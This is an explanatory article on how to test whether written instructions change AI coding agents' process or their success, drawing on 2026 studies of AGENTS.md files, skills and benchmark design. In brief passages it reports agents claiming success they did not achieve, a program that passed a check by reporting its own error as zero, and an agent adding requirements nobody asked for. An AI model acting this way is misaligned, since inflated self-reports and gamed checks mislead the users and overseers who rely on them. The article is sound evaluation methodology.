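# Process changes and outcome changes when AI agents are given instructions

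## What an instruction can change in an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. Written instructions such as "explore the code first", "write tests" or "be thorough" can change how the agent works, what it achieves, both or neither. People often mistake a change in how the agent works for a change in what it achieves, but establishing each requires quite different evidence.

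### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The software around the model, called the harness, lets it act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, a structured request such as "list the files in this folder". The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user and no tool call. By then the agent may have made hundreds of calls, and its main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine.

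Many current models also produce reasoning tokens, in which they work through the problem before and between tool calls. OpenAI hides the text of these tokens from developers but reports how many the model used and bills them as output. The number ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Its trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. The model and harness both shape the trajectory, so testing an agent means testing the two together, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes in its guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

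### Where instructions enter

The system prompt comes from the agent's developer and sets the agent's role and general behaviour. The task message is the user's current request. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in a code repository and holds the project maintainers' standing instructions. A skill is a packaged written procedure for one kind of task, such as reviewing a contract. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow rules, adds two more sources of instructions: the platform's built-in defaults, which users usually cannot edit, and the tool descriptions.

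Where an instruction is stored affects whether it reaches the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation, though Anthropic warns that the model treats the file as context and that nothing enforces it. According to Agent Skills, the skill format's website, an agent at first loads only a skill's name and short description, and loads the full procedure only on demand. A test of a skill can therefore include runs in which the agent never opened it.

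Built-in instructions also change between releases. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) covers 1,886 releases of five coding agents and finds that developers revise the text given to the model, often without recording why. Someone who tries an agent without an instruction in June and with it in July may also be comparing two sets of built-in instructions, which is a good reason to record which release was used each time.

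The effort setting is a control that leaves the prompt's wording unchanged. The user picks a level, such as low, medium or high, and the harness sends it along with the prompt. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the model learned in training how to behave at each level. Given the same prompt at a higher level, it tends to read more files, run more checks and use more tokens of every kind. Adding "Be thorough" to the prompt and raising the effort setting can therefore produce runs that look much alike, and a comparison that changes both at once cannot show which made the difference.

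### Process measures and outcome measures

A process measure describes how the agent worked. An outcome measure describes what the run achieved, and someone or something other than the agent must check it.

In a coding task that Anthropic uses as an illustration, a login page lets people in when they leave the password empty, and the agent must fix it. Process measures include the number of tool calls, the number of files the agent read before its first edit, and the number of times it ran the tests. Outcome measures include whether the page now rejects an empty password, checked with tests the agent cannot see, whether the tests that passed before the change still pass, and whether the security log records the blocked attempt. In a research task that asks for a company's third-quarter revenue, the number of sources the agent opened is a process measure, and whether its figure is correct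 is an outcome measure.

The independent check matters because an agent's closing message is part of its trajectory. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, "I have tested this carefully" at the end of a coding run is no evidence that the code works.

Whether something is part of the process or the outcome can depend on the task. Tests that an agent writes while fixing a bug are part of the process, but if the user asked for a test suite, the tests are the product and their quality is an outcome.

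A rise or fall in a process measure isn't good or bad in itself. Forty steps may reflect careful work or an agent repeating itself without making progress. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026), a paper on cheaper benchmarking, sorts tool calls into reading, writing, validation and other, and interprets the length of a trajectory according to how the task ended.

The usual outcome measure for pass-or-fail tasks is the success rate, the share of tasks whose final result passes.

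### Four possible results

Adding a line such as "run the full test suite before you finish" to an instruction file may change only measures of the agent's process, only measures of its outcomes, both, or neither.

| What moves | How it could come about |
|---|---|
| Neither | The agent already ran the full suite without the line, or it ignored the line. |
| Only process | The agent runs more tests, but they pass anyway, or they reveal faults it cannot repair. |
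| Only outcome | The agent runs tests as often as before, but now runs all of them where it used to run one file, and so catches more faults. |
| Both | The agent runs more tests, one of them fails, and the agent repairs the fault. |

The first case has two different explanations, which can't be told apart by the success rate alone. Huang and colleagues investigated this by withholding rules and observing what agents did unprompted. All 12 models they tested scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that ran against an agent's usual habits than on the full set. Some apparent instruction-following is therefore behavior that agents would have shown anyway.

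If an instruction appears to change only the outcome, the chosen process measures did not capture what changed in the trajectory, since a different result has to come from some difference there. This can easily happen. For example, a line such as "dates in this project put the day first" may change one expression in the code without changing the number of steps, tokens or test runs.

An instruction can make an agent do more work and succeed less often. For example, an agent told to keep checking its work can end up abandoning a correct fix.

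Studies keep finding cases where instructions change an agent's process but not its outcomes. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, for instance, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) report more steps and higher cost with no significant change in success. Skills can show the same pattern. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares runs with and without a skill on 49 tasks. With a skill, the average pass rate rose by 0.34 points, while the trajectories differed in 696 identifiable ways. On 37 tasks, the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill, so there was little room for improvement.

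An instruction that changes only the agent's process still affects the user, because steps and tokens take time and cost money. If the agent does less work and solves just as many tasks, the user saves both. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that instruction files cut mean output from about 5,745 tokens to 4,591, and mean completion time from 163 seconds to 130. Whether such a drop is a saving depends on the success rate, since an agent that gives up early also uses fewer tokens. If the work increases and the success rate stays level, the user pays more and waits longer for the same number of solved tasks. The extra work may still produce something useful, such as tests that the next developer can run. These by-products are outcomes too, and anyone who values them should measure them directly.

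### An invented example

In a hypothetical comparison, an agent attempts each of 100 tasks twice, once without an instruction and once with it. The agent solves 60 tasks both with and without the instruction, but its average number of tool calls per task rises from 20 without the instruction to 26 with it.

In these runs the agent made 30% more tool calls with the instruction, 2,600 against 2,000. It made about 43 calls for every task solved, up from 33. The bill may well have grown by more than 30%, because the harness sends the whole history back to the model with each new query. If the model makes one call at a time, and each call and its result add the same length of text, the model reads 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 of these lengths over a run of 20 calls and 351 over a run of 26, which is two thirds more. Providers reduce this cost by caching, which reuses the computation for the unchanged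 part of the prompt. Even so, input tokens drive the cost of coding agents, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026).

It does not follow that the instruction has no effect on success. One hundred tasks is a small sample for a yes-or-no result. If one treats the arms as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference between the success rates is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

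or 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval then runs from about 14 points worse to 14 points better. The honest reading is that the comparison detected no difference and could easily have missed one of 5 points.

Equal totals don't show that the instruction made no difference to any particular task. If the agent solved 60 tasks in each arm, they may have been the same 60. It may also have solved 45 in both arms, 15 only with the instruction and another 15 only without it. The second pattern would give a reader more reason to look at individual tasks.

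An average increase of six tool calls could mean six more in nearly every run, or sixty more in a tenth of the runs and no change in the rest. The average also doesn't show what the calls were for. If the instruction was "run the tests" and the agent used the extra calls to read files, its behavior changed, but not in the way the person who wrote the instruction intended. The result might also be different with a weaker model or harder tasks.

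### Why people confuse the two

An agent's process is visible in every run. Someone who adds the instruction "write tests first" can open the next trajectory and see that the agent wrote its tests first. But that run yields only one pass or fail, which is very little evidence about whether the agent now passes more often.

In the invented example, the 200 runs give much stronger evidence about the process than about the outcome. If the number of tool calls varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 in each arm, the standard error of the difference in means is about 1.4 calls. The observed rise of 6 calls is more than four times that, which leaves hardly any doubt that the process changed. The success rate, however, is still uncertain by 14 points either way.

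An agent's success rate can vary enough between identical runs to hide the small effect of an instruction. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks without changing anything. Each agent's best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, at a typical level of noise, detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about nine passes through the benchmark, or 4,500 runs, for each version being compared. Hardly anyone who edits an instruction file does that much testing, so most people judge by what they can see.

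What they see also fits the reasonable expectation that more work gives better results. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* remarks that users may naturally expect the more expensive of several runs at a task to be the more accurate. Chance can appear to confirm this. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of one agent on the same task, with the model set to choose its tokens without randomness. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched more widely and solved the task. If a user had added "explore first" between those two runs, the instruction would have seemed to be the reason the second one succeeded.

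## What tests of repository instruction files found

Three studies from 2026 gave coding agents the same tasks with and without a repository instruction file. Two checked the finished code with tests hidden from the agents and detected no change in success. The files made agents do more work in one study, less in another, and about the same amount in the third.

### The largest comparison

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents on two sets of tasks, in about 4,000 runs. The first set, SWE-bench Lite, consists of 300 bug reports from popular Python projects. Those projects have no instruction files, so a model wrote one for each, following the prompts that agent makers recommend. For the second set, CTXBENCH, the researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had committed an instruction file. This let them compare how agents did with no file, a model-written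 file, and the developers' own file. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 Mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder.

The table gives the average change across the four agents. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the files had no effect.

| File, compared with no file | Success rate | Steps per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
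| Model-written, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points (p = 0.87) | +2.45 | +20% |
| Model-written, CTXBENCH | −2 points (p = 0.37) | +3.92 | +23% |
| Developer-written, CTXBENCH | +2.4 points (p = 0.21) | +3.34 | up to +19% |

The increases in steps and cost are all statistically significant, but the changes in success rate are not. However, a gain of 2.4 percentage points with a p-value of 0.21 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 1 point worse to 6 points better. The results therefore don't rule out a gain of three more solved tasks per hundred, which could matter to some teams.

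Some agents' results changed more than the averages. With model-written files, Claude Code fell from 73.2% to 65.2% on CTXBENCH. With developer-written files, Qwen Code rose from 45.7% to 53.6%. Each of these rates has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither change is strong evidence about that agent. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, notes in its guide that developer-written files significantly outperformed model-written ones, by about 4 points. This is a reason to prefer developer-written files, but it is much weaker evidence that either kind is better than no file.

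The agents did not ignore the files. The researchers used a model to label the tool calls and found that agents with an instruction file ran more tests and searched, read, and wrote more files. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05.

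The agents also used more reasoning tokens when given instruction files. With model-written files, GPT-5.2 used 22% more on SWE-bench Lite and 14% more on CTXBENCH, and GPT-5.1 Mini used 14% and 10% more, respectively. With developer-written files, GPT-5.2 used 20% more and GPT-5.1 Mini used 2% more.

Code overviews, which are common in instruction files, had no visible benefit even for the process. Eight of the 12 developer-written files contain one, as do nearly all the files written by three of the four models used to generate them. To test whether overviews help agents find the relevant code, Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before an agent first touched a file that the project's real fix had changed. Instruction files did not meaningfully reduce that number. GPT-5.1 Mini took longer to reach such a file when it had an instruction file, partly because it issued several commands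 to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the harness had already put it in the prompt.

### How the reported conclusion changed

Gloaguen and colleagues have published conflicting summaries of this study. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, said that instruction files tend to reduce success, while the revised version says that they do not generally improve it. Their abstract for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports "no improvement", but their laboratory's page still says that the files "generally reduce task success rates".

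News reports followed the earlier version. InfoQ (2026) repeated the finding of "a marginal negative effect" from model-written files without saying that chance could explain it. The Decoder's *Context files for coding agents often don't help* reported that such files worsened performance in five of eight settings (four agents on two sets of tasks). If the files had no effect and each setting were equally likely to come out better or worse, chance alone would make five or more of the eight worse 36% of the time.

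The Decoder also reported the gain from developer-written files as about 4 percentage points, but the 4% in the first version was a relative figure. Without a file, the agents solved 59.6% of the CTXBENCH tasks on average, and a gain of 2.4 percentage points is 4% of that.

The change in wording matters to a team deciding whether to keep its file. If files reduced success, the team would be better off deleting its file even if steps and tokens were free. The revised results support a narrower conclusion, that the tested files raised costs without detectably improving success.

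### Whether a file saves work or adds it

By contrast, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (January 2026) found that mean output tokens were about 20% lower and median completion time was 28.6% lower (70.3 seconds instead of 98.6) when the repository had an AGENTS.md file. The experiment used one agent, Codex with gpt-5.2-codex, on 124 changes that developers had already merged into 10 repositories. The agent had to recreate each change twice, once with the repository's AGENTS.md in place and once with the file deleted.

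The study ran no hidden tests and explicitly leaves the correctness of the code out of scope. The researchers inspected the output for 50 randomly chosen tasks to confirm that the agent had made substantial edits relevant to the request. This check makes it unlikely that the saving came from aborted runs, but the edits could still be wrong. A hurried reader could easily take the abstract's phrase "comparable task completion behavior" to mean equal success.

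Median output tokens fell by 16.6%, less than the mean, which suggests that much of the reduction came from a few runs with very high output. Median input tokens rose by 3.4% while the mean fell by 9.7%, and neither change was significant. An average run without the instruction file read about 61 tokens for every token it wrote. Since input drives the cost of coding agents, these figures don't establish that the file reduced costs. The evidence that runs finished sooner is stronger, because the mean and median times both fell substantially.

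Part of the disagreement with Gloaguen and colleagues arises because one study measured output tokens and time, while the other measured steps and cost. The tasks also differed. The January study included only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, and it selected instruction files that covered coding conventions, architecture and project descriptions. The choice of agent is a less convincing explanation, because both studies ran Codex with a version of GPT-5.2 and their results still went in opposite directions.

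Gloaguen and colleagues removed one kind of content at a time from the model-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Without the instructions about testing, the mean cost of a task fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on CTXBENCH and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench Lite, both significant reductions. The length of a file showed no clear relation to cost. The files apparently raised costs by telling agents to do more. If so, a file that steers an agent away from expensive work should save money, and the third study contains a small example.

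### A smaller comparison with two agents

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether the way the information reaches the agent matters. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. The tasks came from three Python repositories: pdm (a package manager), firebase-admin-python (a library for a cloud service) and opshin (a compiler). Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions, which produced 288 runs that hidden tests could score.

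In the first arm, the agent had no instruction file. In the "always on" arm, the harness put the full text of the repository's AGENTS.md into the prompt. In the "selective" arm, the agent could open topic pages in a folder, and a short hint told it to consult them. For opshin, those pages matched the AGENTS.md. For the other two repositories, they were about 10 and 18 times as long, so the selective arm there changed both the amount of information and how the agent received it.

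| Arm | Claude Code: runs passed | Codex: runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| Always on | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Selective | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

Success rates hardly differ between the arms, but the comparison had little chance of detecting a difference. Most tasks passed every time or failed every time, regardless of the arm. According to Khatri's simulation, 17 tasks with three repeats would detect a true 30-point change only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point change 80% of the time would take 120 to 200 tasks. The paper's equivalence tests put the effect below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but those limits are based on the same few tasks, and Khatri calls them descriptive.

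The amount of work was also mostly similar across arms. Codex averaged 32 tool calls in every arm. The exception was Claude Code on opshin, whose AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code averaged 3.67 full-suite tests per run without the file, 2.44 with the file always on, and 1.67 in the selective arm. Average completion time fell from 2,689 seconds without the file to 2,066 with it always on and 2,032 in the selective arm, while correctness did not change.

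This is a plausible case of an instruction improving the process without changing the outcome, but the evidence is limited. The counts cover four tasks. One showed no reduction, and another accounts for nearly half of the total drop. Khatri found the pattern while looking for explanations afterwards and labels it exploratory. On firebase-admin-python, Claude Code took 82 seconds longer with the extra context.

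Only one efficiency result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Claude Code created fewer cache tokens, the text a provider stores for reuse, in the selective arm than with no file. Khatri's explanation doesn't account for this difference. Khatri notes that the selective arm puts only a short hint in the prompt, whereas the always-on arm puts in the whole file, but the significant comparison was with the arm that had no file.

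Khatri also proposes that the earlier studies could conflict because they tested different agents, and a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another. The observation about difficulty is useful, since 6 of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for exactly one of the two agents. But it does not resolve the conflict, because only one of the earlier studies measured success, so they have no contradictory findings about it to reconcile. Khatri also describes the work of Gloaguen and colleagues as a study of Claude agents, although three of its four agents ran other models.

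### Files that repeat what the agent can read

One possible reason that instruction files don't help agents solve more tasks, despite the extra work agents do with them, is that the files contain little that agents could not find for themselves. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write the instruction file, deleted the rest of the project's documentation, and ran the agents again, leaving out Claude Code because of its cost. Under these conditions, model-written files improved performance by 2.7% on average and did better than developer-written ones. The gain is consistent with this explanation, but it is about as small as the differences in the main comparison that could not be distinguished from chance.

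Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, gave agents a model-generated description of one source file. When the agent couldn't read the file, it passed an average of 8% of the tests with only the bug report and 71% with the best kind of description. When it could read the file, the benefit disappeared. It solved 33 of 58 tasks from the bug report alone and 29 with a short description added. It solved one task only with the description and five only without it.

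The agent did worse with longer descriptions. On a separate set of 15 tasks, it solved nine with the bug report alone, eight with a short description and four with a full-length one. Arman and Molybog think a full-length description makes the agent more likely to rewrite a file instead of patching it.

A description did help when it contained information missing from the code. In one example, a program decides who may access a resource by applying the first rule that matches. Only the description explains that the program should instead apply rules by priority and let a refusal override a permission of equal priority. A weak model asked to add a function with this behavior failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. The result was the same for two other small programs. Arman and Molybog built these programs for the test, so the results show that such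 text can be decisive, but not how often real projects need it.

The evidence for the null result is flawed because the paper's positive control, which was meant to prove that the evaluation can detect a real improvement, produced a gain of only one task. With information retrieved from related past tasks, the agent solved 15 of 29 tasks instead of 14. However, the contrast between hidden and readable source is large enough to support the main conclusion that a description can substitute for code the agent can't see, but loses most of its value once the agent can open the file.

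There is good evidence, then, that descriptive text is redundant, which would also explain why overviews did not bring agents to the right file any sooner. However, when Gloaguen and colleagues removed the overview from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's success rate on CTXBENCH fell from 68.1% to 62.3%. This is weak evidence against redundancy, since the p-value was 0.15 and success on SWE-bench Lite barely changed, but it is a reason to run a larger test before deleting every overview.

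### Requirements beyond the task

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest on their laboratory page that unnecessary requirements in instruction files make tasks harder. Their results directly support this as an explanation of the extra cost, since the agents used the tools that the files named and became cheaper to run when the testing instructions were removed.

The evidence that such requirements lower success is much weaker. When the testing instructions were removed, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 68.1% to 66.7% on CTXBENCH and rose from 54.4% to 57.7% on SWE-bench Lite. Neither change is significant. The paper treats the rise in reasoning tokens as confirmation that the files made the tasks harder, but a model may also reason more because it has more instructions to consider, without becoming less likely to succeed.

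A single rule can still sharply lower an agent's success rate. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, reports that one line in a rules file led one of four agents to add a requirement that was not in the tasks, and its hidden-test pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Averages over many files and agents can hide such a drop, so a particular file may lower the success rate even if instruction files in general leave it unchanged.

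### Missing skill or missing knowledge

Khatri argues that the files failed to help because the agents lacked skill, and the files could only supply knowledge. The argument begins with four tasks on which an agent came close, failing between one and four of the hidden tests:

- In one opshin task, the agent built the whole optimization that the task required but introduced a bug.
- In another, it had to reject certain arguments under an older version of the rules. It knew the newer version's rule from the code but connected the check wrongly.
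- A third opshin task called for difficult reasoning about data types.
- In the firebase task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired. It wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again.

Khatri judged that none of these failures came from lacking a fact that an AGENTS.md could have provided. A small follow-up experiment reran the firebase task and the opshin task, which is about rejecting arguments, with both agents in all three arms. The existing files did not raise either agent's pass rate on either task. Codex failed all 18 of its runs. Claude Code failed all nine of its opshin runs. On the firebase task it passed two of three runs with no file, one of three with the file always on, and none of three in the selective arm.

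This supports the modest conclusion that these files did not contain what these tasks needed. Four tasks are too few to show that knowledge was not the problem. Skill and knowledge are also hard to separate. Khatri classes the firebase failure as a poor design choice, yet the sentence "renew the token before it expires" might have prevented it. The opshin task with the wrongly connected check lacked what the paper calls an "exact behavioral specification", which a person can write down.

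Other experiments show that information about the particular task can matter a great deal. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) measured how much a weaker model improved with different kinds of help. A test that reproduces the bug brought gains of 19% to 28% across four sets of tasks, and the location of the fault brought 6% to 12%. Another model prepared the help in a separate stage, so some of the gain may reflect that model's work. Even so, a model that succeeds after receiving a reproduction test evidently had the skill to do the rest of the task.

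Gloaguen and colleagues found a similar result when they checked how they had written the CTXBENCH tasks. They replaced the original SWE-bench bug reports with clearer descriptions written by a model. With no instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that wrote the descriptions could see the accepted fix, so the descriptions may contain some hints even though it was told not to reveal the fix. But these increases are several times larger than any average effect of an instruction file in the same study.

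"Skill, not knowledge" is therefore too broad an explanation. On some tasks, the agents did seem to need better engineering, which general project guidance did not supply. On others, they may have needed a specific fact or a clearer statement of what the user wanted, which a file written for the whole repository is unlikely to contain. Khatri leaves open whether context written for a particular task would help. Rerunning the firebase task with the sentence about renewing the token added would be an easy first test.

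## Setting up the comparison

Finding out whether an instruction works requires running the agent on the same tasks with and without it, and recording both how the agent worked and what it achieved. The choices below are listed in the order in which to make them, all before the first run included in the comparison.

### Fix the outcome measure

The outcome measure is chosen first because someone who chooses it after seeing the runs can pick whichever measure happened to change. It also has to be independent of the agent's decision to stop. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a model that submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of them according to an external check. The usual measures are hidden tests, a check of the final state, and expert review.

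Hidden tests are easy to run and apply the same standard to both arms. Khatri took them from the change the project's developers had merged, copied them into the agent's workspace after the run, and counted a run as a pass only if every test passed. Many of the projects that Gloaguen and colleagues used had no suitable tests, so a model wrote them. Each new set had to fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix was in place. The researchers still found tests that were too strict in 25 of the 138 tasks and edited them by hand. One test required a particular error message when only the command's failure mattered.

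A test that rejects every solution wastes a task but favours neither arm. A test can bias the comparison if it is strict about something the instruction changes. For example, an agent told to "write helpful error messages" could fail the unedited test above because it followed the instruction.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of coding tasks, are broken. Some tests require details that aren't in the prompt, some prompts mislead the agent, and some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

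Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, logged 28 defects in their own hidden checks. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. One of the two checks that accepted incorrect work was for a fluid-flow task, and a 134-line program that simulated nothing passed it in full after the researchers renamed one output field. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task description and reported its own error as zero, and the check used that reported figure. The remedy is to recompute every such number from the files the agent leaves behind.

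A check may be faulty if the method prescribed by the task can't reach the passing score. Liu and colleagues tested their own tasks this way and found four thresholds that were too tight. A check may also be faulty if several independent attempts agree with each other but disagree with the reference answer. Models can share a mistake, so agreement is a reason to investigate the reference but doesn't prove it wrong.

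A final-state check examines what exists when the run ends, such as a reservation in a database, and accepts any route to it, so it suits tasks with many valid solutions. Liu and colleagues, for example, required a rebuilt accounting system to balance to the cent after every document. However, the check covers only the parts of the state that someone thought to inspect. An agent that books the right flight but also cancels another passenger's will pass unless the check covers cancellations too.

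Expert review covers qualities that tests miss. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test pass rates. The reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem.

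The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so the size of the gap may not hold for current agents. The gap still matters for testing instructions. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the code-quality problems, and a file of project conventions might well do so without changing how many hidden tests pass. A comparison that used only hidden tests would then show no benefit.

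Review is also a noisy measure. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that their projects had already merged. Anyone using reviewers should mix in some known good patches, as METR did, and conceal which arm each patch came from. The reviewers' brief must also fit the instruction being tested. METR asked its reviewers to ignore missing tests, so they would have given an agent no credit for obeying "write tests".

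For most coding instructions, hidden tests are the sensible main measure. If the instruction concerns style, readability or project conventions, blinded review should replace or at least accompany them.

### Choose tasks the agent sometimes solves

An instruction can't raise the success rate on a task the agent always solves, and it is unlikely to raise it on a task that is far too hard for the agent. Most of the information about a gain comes from the tasks in between, which Khatri calls borderline.

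Researchers have to measure difficulty separately for each agent. Across Khatri's 15 shared tasks, the two agents' pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.75, so tasks that were hard for one were usually hard for the other. But tasks that were borderline for one agent were often not borderline for the other. On one pdm task, Claude Code passed four of nine runs and Codex passed none. On another, Claude Code passed all nine and Codex passed six. Khatri had screened 84 candidate tasks with Codex to find more borderline ones, and some of the tasks added this way were of little use for studying Claude Code.

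Screening takes several runs per task. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task will give a mixed result in three runs 75% of the time, and will otherwise pass or fail all three. An agent with a 90% chance will give a mixed result 27% of the time. A small screen therefore misses some useful tasks and lets in some easy ones, which is tolerable as long as nobody reuses the screening runs in the comparison.

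Reusing the runs that were used to select the tasks as the baseline can make a worthless instruction look good. *VibeMemBench* (2026) provides an example. It tests memory systems for coding agents, which add notes from earlier work on a project to the agent's prompt. As a control, the researchers instead added a few everyday sentences about dumplings, the weather and a cat on a sofa. Each model attempted 111 tasks four times with the sentences and four times without. The table gives the change in success rate, first for all the tasks and then for only those that the model had failed at least once without the sentences. The second column of figures is calculated from the published counts.

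| Model | All tasks | Tasks failed at least once without the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | −3.4 points | +2.8 points |
| glm-5 | −0.7 points | +3.3 points |
| kimi-k2.7-code | −0.7 points | +2.7 points |

The sentences about dumplings seem to help once the "saturated" tasks are dropped, probably because of regression to the mean. Some of the remaining tasks are there only because the model happened to do badly in its runs without the sentences, and it tends to do better on them in the next set. Using the same runs both to drop tasks and as the baseline therefore biases the result. Screening tasks with one set of runs, discarding those runs, and then running every arm afresh avoids this bias.

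In the main results of *VibeMemBench*, added notes similarly helped on tasks that a model had been failing and hurt on tasks that it had always solved. The paper attributes this pattern to room for improvement. Chance must explain part of it, since the irrelevant sentences produced the same pattern, but chance does not explain all of it. On tasks that they had not always solved, the three models gained 25 to 31 solved runs with useful notes, compared with 6 to 10 with the irrelevant sentences.

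Choosing tasks because the treatment helped on them is worse still. *VibeMemBench* kept a task only if a note had raised a particular model's success rate on it, and for each task it kept the note that produced the largest gain. In the runs used for this selection, that model's success rate rose from 43.2% to 78.6%. Five other models gained between 0 and 4.5 points with the same notes and tasks. The change of model may explain some of the difference, but the researchers warn that chance inflated the first model's gain.

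A few easy tasks are still worth keeping because they can reveal harm. In Dhuri's study, the agent that did much worse with one added rule had almost no room to improve and much room to decline. The easy tasks should form a separate group, chosen in advance. Results from borderline tasks also need to be scaled by the share of such tasks in everyday work. If 30% of a team's tasks are borderline and the instruction adds 10 points on those and nothing elsewhere, the team gains 3 points overall.

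### Choose the arms

Running the agent with and without the instruction shows whether adding the text makes a difference, but not whether its meaning is the cause, because any addition lengthens the prompt and may disturb the agent's behaviour. A third arm with neutral text of the same length, in the same place and format, helps to separate the effect of the instruction's meaning from the effect of adding text.

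The irrelevant sentences about dumplings in *VibeMemBench* changed the agents' process as well as their results. glm-5 averaged 77.1 steps per run without notes, 66.2 with useful notes and 69.3 with the irrelevant text. deepseek-v4-pro averaged 50.3 steps without notes, 47.6 with useful notes and 47.1 with the irrelevant text. Only kimi-k2.7-code took fewer steps with useful notes but about as many with the irrelevant text as with no notes. The paper gives no confidence intervals for steps, but without this control a reader would have credited the useful notes with reductions that two of the models also showed with irrelevant text. The irrelevant passage was the same for every task and differed in length from the notes, so a stricter control would match the number of tokens.

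A control of this kind also prevented a wrong conclusion about why some notes did harm. The researchers suspected stray instructions copied from old transcripts. In 62 cases where a model had done worse with such notes, they tested two changes separately, deleting the suspect lines in one arm and the same number of other lines at random in another. They had said in advance that they would blame the instructions only if the first deletion helped and the second did not. The average number of successful runs out of four rose by 0.60 after the first deletion, from 1.37 to 1.97, and by 0.48 after the second. They therefore rejected that explanation and concluded that the volume of text caused the harm.

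The conclusion about volume is less secure than the rejection. The 62 cases were chosen because the model had done badly in them, and the researchers compared the new runs with those same bad runs. Some recovery would be likely even with the original notes unchanged, and the test had no arm that reran those notes to measure how much of the recovery was luck. The fair comparison is between the two sets of new runs, which differ by only 0.12 solved runs out of four.

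A longer instruction may need more than one control. *mimeo* (2026), a study of instruction files compiled from the published work of well-known experts, compared four conditions:

- no file
- a single instruction of about 33 words naming the expert
- a file of similar length and format that a model wrote from memory
- the file compiled from the expert's work.

If agents perform better with the compiled file than with no file, but no better than with the one written from memory, the test has detected no benefit from compiling it.

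For a short instruction such as "Run the full test suite before you finish", the neutral text could be "This project started as a student exercise in Vienna". It should sound like something from a real file but not require any work.

Comparing an instruction with its opposite is useful where the opposite is safe and sensible. For example, the opposite of "read the relevant files before editing" might be "start editing as soon as you have a likely cause". If the agent takes more steps under both than with no instruction, the increase probably comes from having any instruction about method. If it reads far more under one than the other but succeeds equally often, that suggests the amount of reading matters little on these tasks, and it is better evidence than a comparison with the agent's usual behavior can give.

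Each arm must also give the agent only the instructions intended for that arm. Khatri removed AGENTS.md from the workspace in every arm because an agent in the "no file" arm could otherwise have opened it. The instructions should reach the agent as they will in daily use. Khatri's harness put the full text into the prompt on every turn, which is a stronger intervention than leaving a file for the agent to find. If an arm changes both the delivery and the amount of text, as Khatri's selective arm did in two projects, either change or both could explain a difference in results.

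### Hold everything else fixed

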